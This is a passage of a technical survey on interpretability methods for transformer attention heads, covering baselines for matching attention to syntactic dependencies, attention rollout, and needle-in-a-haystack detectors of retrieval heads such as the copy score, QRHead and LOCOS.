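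The reading position is easy to get wrong. A decoder predicts the token at position $i+1$ from the stream at position $i$, so if the answer to a question is "Kyoto", the row to check belongs to the last token before "Kyoto". The row for "Kyoto" itself shows what the model reads once it already has the answer. A circuit with several steps has several reading positions. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head's reading position is right after the first copy of the repeated token, and the induction head's is at the second copy, so each head needs its own $D$.

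A verb's object usually comes after the verb, so a causal mask stops the verb from attending to it. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, therefore compared GPT-2 small's attention with syntactic links in three ways, counting attention from parent to dependent, from dependent to parent, and in either direction. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of words.

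Annotators mark dependencies between words, so attention between tokens must first be converted to attention between words. The usual conversion comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). When a word is split into several tokens, the attention weights to those tokens are added and the weights from them are averaged, so the weights from each word still sum to 1. In a decoder, that average includes weights from the word's earlier tokens, which the model computes without access to the rest of the word.

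The last precaution is to choose heads on one part of the data and score them on another. Suppose a model has 384 heads, each attends to the right word 30% of the time, and a researcher tests them all on 100 links. If the heads' errors are independent, the best one will score about 43% by luck. On 100 new links, it will most likely score around 30%.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Synthetic data gives the exact dependencies for every row, as in the hidden-graph task or the linear maps that Baherwani and colleagues used. But $D$ marks only direct links. In a chain, a grandparent also carries information about the current token, so a head that attends to it gets useful information, even though this is an error under $D$. The results also apply only to models trained on such data, and these models are usually small.

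To test a full-size model against an exactly known dependency, a researcher can plant a fact in a long text and ask about it, as in a needle-in-a-haystack test. The fact should be invented, because a model can answer questions about familiar facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, from its training alone. A planted sentence may also attract attention because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Adding a second sentence that is equally out of place but irrelevant to the question helps to separate this effect from retrieval of the answer. The method provides only one known dependency per question and no information about those in the rest of the text.

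Human annotation covers large amounts of natural text. In a dependency parse, every word except one has a parent that it modifies or completes. In "the dog chased a cat", the parent of "dog" and "cat" is "chased", and the parent of "the" is "dog". These links follow linguists' conventions, which a model need not follow. In phrases like "the dog's tail", one of the attention heads that Clark and colleagues found links the "'s" to "tail", whereas the annotation links "dog" to "tail". They counted the head's link as correct. Parses of large corpora usually come from software, which adds errors. A word's syntactic parent also may not be what the model needs to predict the next token.

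### What the measures miss

For a set $R$ of reading positions with known targets, the average weight on the target is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \le i} D_{ij}\, a_{ij}$$

Gopalani and Hu used a similar measure, called attention progress. A second measure, top-1 accuracy, is the share of rows in which the largest weight falls on a target. The third common measure, entropy, doesn't use $D$, so a low value doesn't mean that the head attends to the right place.

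The average weight depends on the length of the text, since uniform attention gives a target 0.1 among ten positions and 0.001 among a thousand. It also depends on how one treats attention sinks. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads, so they excluded it from their analysis. Suppose a head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to the target and 0.01 to everything else. Excluding the first token raises the target's share to 0.67, which looks like strong retrieval, but the target's weight in the head's output is still only 0.02. It is safer to report the target's share both with and without the first token.

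Top-1 accuracy does not measure margins. A target with an attention weight of 0.02 counts as a success if every other position has less, and a target with 0.40 counts as a failure if another position has 0.45.

A small invented example shows how the measures behave. There are five positions, and each one after the first has a single parent.

| Reading position | Parent | Attention to positions 1, 2, … | Weight on parent | Largest weight on | Two back |
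|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |

The average weight on the parent is 0.65, about twice the 0.32 that uniform attention would give. The largest weight falls on the parent in three rows out of four. Both results suggest that the head has learned the graph.

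But the rule "always look two tokens back" also gets three out of four right, without using the graph. A head that followed this rule and attended to the first token when there was nothing two back would get all four. So these data can't show that the head does more than follow a fixed offset. Showing that would require examples with parents at varying distances.

Part of the advantage over uniform attention is also unrelated to the graph. The head gives little weight to the position it reads from, which is never its own parent. Spreading attention evenly over only the earlier positions would already give parents an average of 0.52.

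Reversing the order of the weights in each row would leave the entropy of each row unchanged, but the average weight on the parent would drop from 0.65 to 0.20, which is less than uniform attention would give it.

### Which baseline rules out what

A fixed-offset baseline measures how often the target lies at the most common distance. Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2 small shows why this matters. The head whose attention agreed best with syntactic links placed 42% of its weight on them. But it was a previous-token head, and 42% of adjacent tokens in their text were syntactically linked, so a head that always attended to the previous token, regardless of syntax, would get the same score.

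Later rules for selecting heads include a comparison with a fixed offset. In Timkey and Linzen's experiment, four heads qualified as subject heads because their largest attention weight at a verb fell on the subject at least 10% more often than a fixed offset would predict.

An untrained model of the same design shows how much of the match comes from the architecture and from picking the best of many heads. This baseline is easy to beat because an untrained model hasn't learned syntax or even to attend to the previous word. A model trained on scrambled sentences is a stricter control, since it has learned which words occur together but not how they are ordered. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested one such model in *Representation of syntax in LLMs* and could not reproduce any of their syntax findings in it.

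Shuffling the targets tests whether a match could be an accident. In the worked example, picking each position's parent at random from the positions before it gives 24 possible graphs. Only one of them, in which position 5 depends on position 4, fits the attention rows better than the true graph does. A random graph therefore fits at least as well as the true one 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time. Four rows are too few for a firm conclusion, and even a clear result would not exclude the "two back" rule, which also fits the true graph better than it fits most random graphs.

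*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) uses prompts that contain examples with numerical scores. In every model tested, some heads had query–key products that correlated with the scores at above 0.6. Shuffling the scores among the examples reduced the average correlation for these heads to 0.03, so the match depended on which example had which score.

Shuffling only the labels used in the analysis should destroy any real match, including one based on position. If one instead moves the targets within the text, a head that finds them by content should attend to them in their new positions and keep its score, while a head that relies on position should lose it.

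### The syntax studies of 2019 to 2021

Much of this method comes from research on whether attention heads learn grammar. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 144 heads and no causal mask, on newspaper text with annotated parses. For each head and each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from that word as the head's prediction of the syntactic link. They tested predictions from child to parent and from parent to child, and compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset.

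In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They ignored the direction of the links and added an untrained BERT as a second baseline. The table shows the percentage of links found for five common relations.

| Relation | Clark and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset | Htut and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT |
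|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

Heads appear to succeed on every relation when the baseline is the untrained model. They also do much better than the fixed-offset baseline on objects and determiners, moderately better on subjects, and only slightly better on adjectives and adverbs. An English adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a head can do well on adjectives by attending to the next word. The two studies used different model sizes and texts but report nearly the same figures for objects, so the object heads are unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

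Results for rare relations are less reliable. Htut and colleagues report that BERT got better at long-distance clause links after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For clauses that serve as subjects, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. All seven figures they give for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the sample probably had 27 such clauses, and the improvement would be four more clauses correct. The untrained model also got its highest score, 22.2%, on this relation, as expected when the best of 384 heads is chosen on very few examples.

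Neither study found a head that covers syntax as a whole. The best single head in Clark and colleagues' test found the parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a full tree from each head's attention weights by choosing the tree with the largest total weight. These trees were not much better than one that links each word to its neighbour, even though the correct root was supplied.

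In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) extended the tree test to 18 languages using multilingual BERT. For each pair of words, they multiplied the attention weights in the two directions, then built the tree from the products. The best head found 47% of the links in English, compared with 36% for a baseline that links adjacent words. The gap was similar in Czech (53% against 40%), but only one point in French, Italian and Chinese, a difference that could come from choosing the best of 144 heads.

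Comparing languages also helps show whether a head follows syntax or position. The most common offset finds 39% of subjects in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object often stands between the subject and the verb. The ninth head in layer 3 found 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi. No single offset would do that, so this is better evidence that the head responds to grammar than a high score in English alone.

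Ravishankar and colleagues then trained the model to parse. The best head's score in English rose to 71%, but they measured it on the sentences they had used for training, so part of the rise may be memorisation. They also trained one type of parameter at a time and were surprised to find that training the value parameters raised the average head's score more than training the queries or keys, which determine the attention weights. This is probably because values change what a head writes into the residual stream, from which later layers compute their queries and keys.

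### Several heads, several targets

If different heads handle different relations, no single head will match the whole of $D$. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict each word's parent from the weights of all 144 heads. It predicted 61% of parents correctly, and 77% when it was also given word vectors, which let it rely on different heads for different words.

A trained classifier can learn the task by itself, so it needs its own baselines. The same classifier scored 30% when given attention from a BERT with trained embeddings but untrained layers. A network given only the word vectors and the distance between the words scored 58%. Attention therefore adds a good deal to the information in words and distance, but a classifier given only attention weights does barely better than that network.

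*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in models that transform sentences. Zeroing components one at a time showed that several heads contributed to each type of transformation and that none was a bottleneck. Comparing attention patterns cannot detect the contribution of feed-forward blocks, which accounted for 65% of the total effect.

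When an output has two parents, as in the extended graph task, one head may attend to the first and another to the second. Each head then puts all its attention weight on correct positions but covers only half of the links. One should therefore also check, for every link in $D$, whether at least one head covers it.

A head can instead look weaker than it is when a fact appears twice and only one copy is counted. If a text states twice that Yuki lives in Kyoto, either statement is enough to answer the question, but a head that scores them equally can give each at most half its weight. Summing the weight on both is a better measure, and top-1 accuracy should accept either. When Clark and colleagues tested coreference, the links between expressions that refer to the same thing, they counted a head as right if it attended most to any earlier mention of the same person or object. Their best head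 got 65%, against 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

### Patterns that depend on the input

Averaging attention patterns across texts before comparing them with $D$ can hide retrieval. Suppose the target is at position 2 in half the texts and at position 3 in the other half, and a head always puts all its weight on the target. The average pattern gives each position 0.5, so the head appears to split its weight between them. To see that the head attends to the target every time, one has to score each text separately and then average the scores.

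Vig and Belinkov measured how much a head's pattern changes from one input to the next:

$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \lvert a_{ij}(x) - \bar a_{ij} \rvert}{2 \sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the texts and $\bar a_{ij}$ is the average weight across them. The previous-token head with the best syntactic match scored 0.004, close to the minimum of zero. A high value shows that a head responds to content, but not whether it responds to the right content.

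An average score can mislead in the same way. A mean weight of 0.65 could come from a head that gives the target 0.65 every time, or from one that gives it 1 in 65% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second head may be responding to a condition that $D$ leaves out. BERT's object head behaves somewhat like the second one. Clark and colleagues report that objects attend to their verbs in this head, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator token, which serves as an attention sink.

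Reporting results by relation and by distance shows such differences. Vigneaux and colleagues did this for probes that reconstruct parse trees from a model's internal vectors, rather than from its attention. In all five models they studied, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Two factors, the typical distance between linked words and the variety of parent words, predicted most of the variation between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that attention heads have trouble encoding relations with very diverse parents, but they didn't test heads directly.

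### Routes through several layers

A position can receive information from a target it never attends to, through an intermediate position, and no single attention pattern has a weight for that indirect link.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout for such cases. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in layer $l$ into one matrix $P^{(l)}$, then mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Multiplying the layers together adds up all the routes:

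$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} P^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Suppose that in the first layer, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 and position 3 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.8 and keeps 0.2 for itself. Mixing halves the 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.45 and 0.4, and their product, 0.18, is position 3's rollout weight on position 1. Its weights on positions 2 and 3 are 0.22 and 0.60, so the row still sums to 1.

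Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow between two positions. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so position 1 gets 0.4 in this example instead of 0.18.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. It measures a word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and recording how the prediction changes. In the last layer, attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with importance, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment task with a different model, where gradients were used to measure importance, all three correlated only weakly with it in the last layer, between 0.09 and 0.14.

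Rollout assumes that attention weights are the proportions in which information mixes. It leaves out the OV circuits, so a head that attends to a target but writes nothing from it still contributes its full weight. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, and its equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how information propagates through attention, not how the hidden vectors change.

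In decoders, rollout is biased toward the first token, as Abnar and Zuidema point out. The first position can read only from itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. If three positions attend uniformly to everything the mask allows, rollout over 12 layers assigns 94% of the last position's weight to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can read. At a minimum, one should compare a rollout with the one that uniform attention produces.

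*AtMan* (2023) evaluates rollout on generative decoders. On a question-answering dataset with marked evidence, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. On images, rollout put large false peaks on the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison, and they had to adapt rollout to a type of model it wasn't designed for. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on rollout in decoders.

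### What later work made of the syntax heads

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts Clark and colleagues' test to the Pythia models, scoring each head by the share of words whose strongest attention link joins a child and its parent. The paper examines why models' predictions become less humanlike at a certain point in training. Ablating heads one at a time did not show that any particular heads, including the syntactic ones, caused the decline.

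In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs syntactic attention to learn grammar. In their training runs, attention abruptly began to match parse trees more closely, and soon afterwards the model got better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then added a term to the loss that penalised attention between syntactically linked words. With this penalty, accuracy on the grammar test after 100,000 steps was 67%, compared with 74% for the normal model.

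Rewarding syntactic attention instead of penalising it left grammar accuracy at 74%, but the error in predicting masked words rose from 1.77 to 2.39. Among normally trained models with different random starts, those whose attention matched syntax more closely were no better at grammar. A closer match therefore doesn't indicate a better model. The penalty experiment does suggest that learning grammar depends partly on syntactic attention. But most syntactic links are short, so the penalty may also have disrupted attention to nearby words in general.

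The syntax heads that Timkey and Linzen redirected had limited influence on GPT-2's predictions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found similar cases in a translation task where the right wording depends on context, such as a noun's gender or the level of formality. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, many heads attended strongly to the relevant words, but raising their weight on those words to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. Lowering the weight below its usual level had no statistically significant effect on the translations for the heads tested, which suggests that the lack of improvement was not because these heads were already attending as well as they needed to.

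## How are retrieval heads found in large language models?

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to inspect by hand, and ordinary text has no labels showing which earlier words a later word depends on. Researchers therefore plant a fact in a long text, ask the model about it, and automatically score every head by how it treats the tokens of that fact. Different detection methods select different heads, partly because they define retrieval differently.

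### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023 to measure how well language models handle long contexts. The tester inserts a short sentence, the needle, into a long and unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that the needle answers. One widely used needle is a sentence saying that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The tester repeats this with haystacks of different lengths and with the needle at different positions from beginning to end.

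The needle has to state something the model wouldn't come up with without reading the text. A model might suggest visiting the Golden Gate Bridge on its own, but it is unlikely to suggest eating a sandwich in one particular park.

The needle-in-a-haystack test is convenient for finding retrieval heads because the model usually answers by repeating the needle. Each answer token then has a known source, the same token in the needle, so one question provides about one ground-truth dependency per needle token.

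### Counting copied tokens

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* introduced the first of these detectors, which counts how often a head appears to copy from the needle:

1. The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, the detector finds the position to which the head gives its largest attention weight.
2. The head gets credit if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is generating.
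3. At the end, the number of needle tokens the head got credit for is divided by the length of the needle.

With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g$ for the tokens the head copied, the score is

$$S_{\text{copy}} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 7 of them, its score is 0.7. The researchers averaged this over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

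The tests covered models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), including versions with further training for chat or longer contexts. In every model, only about 3% to 6% of the heads passed the threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copied a needle token. The scores of a model and its further-trained versions had correlations above 0.8, so the later training mostly kept the same retrieval heads. Between families the correlation was below 0.1. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and the same kind of head can have a different number in each model, so this low correlation doesn't show that the families retrieve differently.

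To check whether the models relied on these heads, the researchers masked them, which removes their contribution, and ran the test with new needles. With the top 50 heads masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. As the researchers masked more heads, the model first left out part of the needle, for example recalling the sandwich but not the park, and later made up an answer.

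Unmasked models also failed sometimes. When a model gave an irrelevant detail from the haystack, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When it made up an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

The same heads also affect performance on tasks other than the needle test. In Mistral 7B, masking them reduced the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. Masking also hurt performance on reasoning problems when the model wrote out its steps, but had little effect when it gave only the answer. A model that writes out its steps has to keep using information from the question and from its earlier steps.

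Like top-1 accuracy, the copy score depends only on which token gets the largest attention weight, so a head gets no credit if an attention sink outweighs the right token. The score also doesn't measure the OV circuit, so a head can score perfectly without writing anything useful. And it requires the source and output tokens to be the same, which excludes heads that retrieve information in any other form.

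### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. Their detector, QRHead, measures how much attention the tokens of a question give to the passages needed to answer it. With $Q$ for the positions of the question and $G$ for the positions of the relevant passages, a head's score on one example is

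$$S_{\text{QR}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}$$

and its final score is the average over all examples. If a question had two tokens, and they gave the relevant passage 0.3 and 0.5 of their attention, the score would be 0.4.

QRHead requires labels for the relevant passages, but not the answer. It measures attention from the question tokens, whereas the copy score measures attention from the positions where the model generates its answer. QRHead can therefore find heads that locate the relevant passage while the model is still processing the question.

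Zhang and colleagues ranked heads using 70 examples from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether chat assistants remember earlier conversations. Its irrelevant passages are more realistic distractors than the filler text in a needle test. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 heads from this ranking made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by copy score hurt performance much less, even though those heads had been selected using needle tests.

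The two detectors' rankings shared only 8 heads in their top 32 and 32 heads in their top 64. Random selections from 1,024 heads would share about 1 and 4, respectively. The rankings therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, but they differ in which heads they place highest.

The attention of these heads can also be used to search for relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention they received from the top 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, after subtracting the attention each passage received when the question was replaced with "N/A". On a task of checking claims about books, 97.0% of the relevant passages ranked in the top five, compared with 95.4% for a similar method that uses all the model's heads. The heads had been selected on LongMemEval, so the ranking carried over to a new task. This shows that the attention weights contain information about relevance,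 but not that the model uses it.

### Measuring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues' detector, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), scores heads using the contribution $\phi_{ij}$, which is how much a head raises the logit of the correct answer token through what it reads at position $j$. In their Eiffel Tower example, LOCOS ranks the head with a weight of 0.08 and a contribution of 1.3 above the one with a weight of 0.30 and no contribution.

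At each step where the model generates a correct answer token, LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle. It then subtracts what a stretch of the same length contributes on average in the rest of the text. For a set $N$ of $m$ needle positions, out of $n$ positions in total, this gives

$$C_i = \sum_{j \in N} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_{ij}$$

The head's score is the average of $C_i$ over all such steps, in all the tests where the model's answer was mostly right.

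Gema and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, in which a 3,000-token text contains a 12-token needle. The needle contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 other tokens therefore contributes 0.23, and $C_i$ is about 4.5. The head gets a high score even though most of what it adds to the logit comes from outside the needle, because LOCOS measures how much more the needle contributes than other text of the same length.

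One study selected and tested heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions depend on the meaning of the needle (the fact hidden in the long text) and can't be answered by matching words alone. The copy score hardly works there. The best head's average score was 0.97 on ordinary needles but only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. They disabled the top heads in each ranking by replacing their queries with an average query, then scored the model's answers to 800 new questions by their overlap with the correct answers. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

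| How the heads were ranked | Score without the top 5 | Score without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score, on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

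LOCOS differs from the copy score in more than one way, so Gema and colleagues also tested a version that compares the needle with the rest of the text but uses the attention weights $a_{ij}$ instead of the contributions $\phi_{ij}$. Removing its top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the copy score in this model therefore comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half from including what the head writes.

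The benefit of including the write varied between models. It was also clear in Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-32B, where removing the heads selected by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for those selected by attention alone. The two versions did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version lowered the score more at larger head counts. Removing its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

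One possible reason is that $\phi_{ij}$ includes only a head's direct effect on the logit and misses what later layers do with its output. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for this with a tuned lens, a linear map fitted for each layer that estimates how later layers will transform the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, the correction closed much of the gap at large head counts, but the first few heads it selected mattered less than those LOCOS selected. The result for this model remains unexplained.

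The ablation results could also be circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all of them negative, and found little effect. They describe these as heads that raise the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and *lowers* the answer's logit, like the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Removing such a head shouldn't hurt the model, which weakens this control. Removing the top LOCOS heads didn't impair arithmetic or recall of memorised facts, even though those answers also depend on raising the right logit. This is better evidence against circularity.

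The heads also mattered on two benchmarks that weren't used to select them. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking an object through a story. Across six models and two benchmarks, removing the heads ranked highest by LOCOS reduced accuracy more than the other rankings tested in only 6 of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the heads with the highest copy scores reduced accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo. Some of the facts these questions ask for can probably be copied word for word.

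### Why the lists differ

The three detectors look for related but different behaviour.

| | Copy score | QRHead | LOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the head reads from | Positions that generate the answer | Positions in the question | Positions that generate the answer |
| What earns a high score | Attending most to the token being generated | Giving the relevant passage a lot of attention | Raising the answer's logit from the needle |
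| Information needed | The needle's position and tokens | The relevant passages | The needle's position and the correct answer |
| Heads it can miss | Those that retrieve without copying | Those that become active only during the answer | Those that act through later layers |

Even methods that measure effects on the answer can rank different heads highest. Gema and colleagues also ranked the heads of two models by activation patching. They ran each model with and without the needle, copied one head's output at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how far this shifted the model towards the correct answer. The top 10 heads by this measure included only 2 of the top 10 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B.

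Patching can underrate a head when other heads supply the same information, because restoring that head alone may change little. LOCOS measures each head's direct contribution whether or not other heads could replace it, but leaves out indirect contributions. Gema and colleagues therefore interpret the top LOCOS heads as a group that the model relies on collectively, rather than as heads that are each important.

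### Different heads for different tokens

A head's average score doesn't show when it was active. In the research that introduced the copy score, some heads copied the whole needle, while others copied only certain parts, such as "eating a sandwich". In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copy criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copied most often, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.35, which for sets of typical size means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads were on the fixed list.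 The similarity between the active heads at one step and the next was 0.28, so fewer than half stayed active for the next token.

When Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12. They conclude that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool. But with 13 active heads and 100 on the list, the similarity can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of them were. The results are more consistent with a fixed pool of about 100 heads, a tenth of the model's heads, with different ones active at different steps, plus a long tail of heads that copy only rarely.

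To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step twice, first to find the heads that were copying and then with those heads masked. Llama 3.1 8B then failed the needle test almost completely, while masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. The comparison favours the changing selection, because it removes exactly the heads that are about to copy the next token, while the fixed list always includes some idle ones. The result still shows that other heads can't easily replace the masked ones. In another experiment, masking up to 20 of the active heads caused several heads from the fixed list to start copying, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.

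Lin and colleagues found similar changes from token to token on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts. On this benchmark, they replaced the copy criterion with the share of a head's attention on the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens.

They also trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden vector, then let the model see only the parts of the text that the top five predicted heads attended to. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an F1 score of 0.559 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.510 for five fixed heads. The advantage was at most 0.02 in three other models, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better (0.539 against 0.499). Tracking the active heads at each step describes retrieval more precisely, but a fixed list is often nearly as useful.

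### Different heads for different tasks

Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, created eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each task, they ranked the heads in three models (7 to 8 billion parameters each) by attention from the question. They then ablated the top heads for one task and tested the model on all eight. Heads selected on one task generally mattered for the others too, so the tasks seem to share a pool of heads within each model.

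When removing the heads selected on a particular task did a lot of damage in one model, removing the heads selected on the same task in another model often didn't. The damage from removing each pool of heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The models agreed more on which tasks suffered when retrieval heads were removed, with one model's results explaining 18% to 59% of the variation in another's. Some tasks may depend more on retrieval, whichever heads perform it.

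All eight tasks involve extracting facts from the same type of document, and heads may transfer less well between tasks that differ more. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) used cosine similarity to compare copy scores across different kinds of task in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, after training the models to handle longer texts. The similarity is 1 when two tasks give all heads the same relative scores and 0 when no head scores on both. Two question-answering tasks had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral.

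Their third task gave the model a statement and asked for the numbers of the documents that support it. The model has to find the supporting text and then output the document's number, which appears elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues scored heads separately for attending to the supporting text and for copying the number. The similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral. Finding the evidence and copying the answer can therefore involve almost entirely different heads, even within one task. A needle test can't reveal this because the evidence and the answer are in the same sentence.

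Training data also affects how many heads learn to retrieve. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on either real MuSiQue questions or synthetic versions of them, then counted every head with a copy score above zero, a much looser criterion than a threshold of 0.1.

| Training data | Heads with a positive score | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 0.45 |
| Realistic synthetic text | 112 | 0.41 |
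| Symbolic lookup tables | 74 | about 0.32 |

Most of the heads that developed with synthetic data were also among the 129. Across datasets, models did better on the real task when their head scores were more similar to those of the model trained on real data. But models with equally similar scores still differed widely in performance, so having similar heads did not guarantee good performance.

Zhao and colleagues then patched activations from the model trained on real data into the others. On a single-fact question-answering task, patching the retrieval heads that both models shared raised the F1 score of the model trained on symbolic data from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 for patching random heads. The symbolic data had therefore trained the right heads, but there was still a problem with those heads or with the information reaching them from earlier layers. Results on other datasets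 were mixed, and patching sometimes lowered the score.

### In-context and parametric heads

A model can often answer a question either from the text or from what it learned in training. Planting an invented fact rules out answering from memory, but it doesn't show which heads would be involved if both sources were available. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases. In one condition, the text contained a false fact, for example that the boxer Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter, and the model answered from the text. In the other, there was no text and the model answered correctly from memory.

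AttnLRP measures how much each head contributes to an answer. It starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the network, dividing the logit among the components that produced it. In one study, each head's score was its average contribution with the text in the prompt minus its average contribution without it. The 100 heads with the highest scores are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads. A head that contributes equally strongly in both conditions scores near zero and belongs to neither group, so the two groups don't cover all heads.

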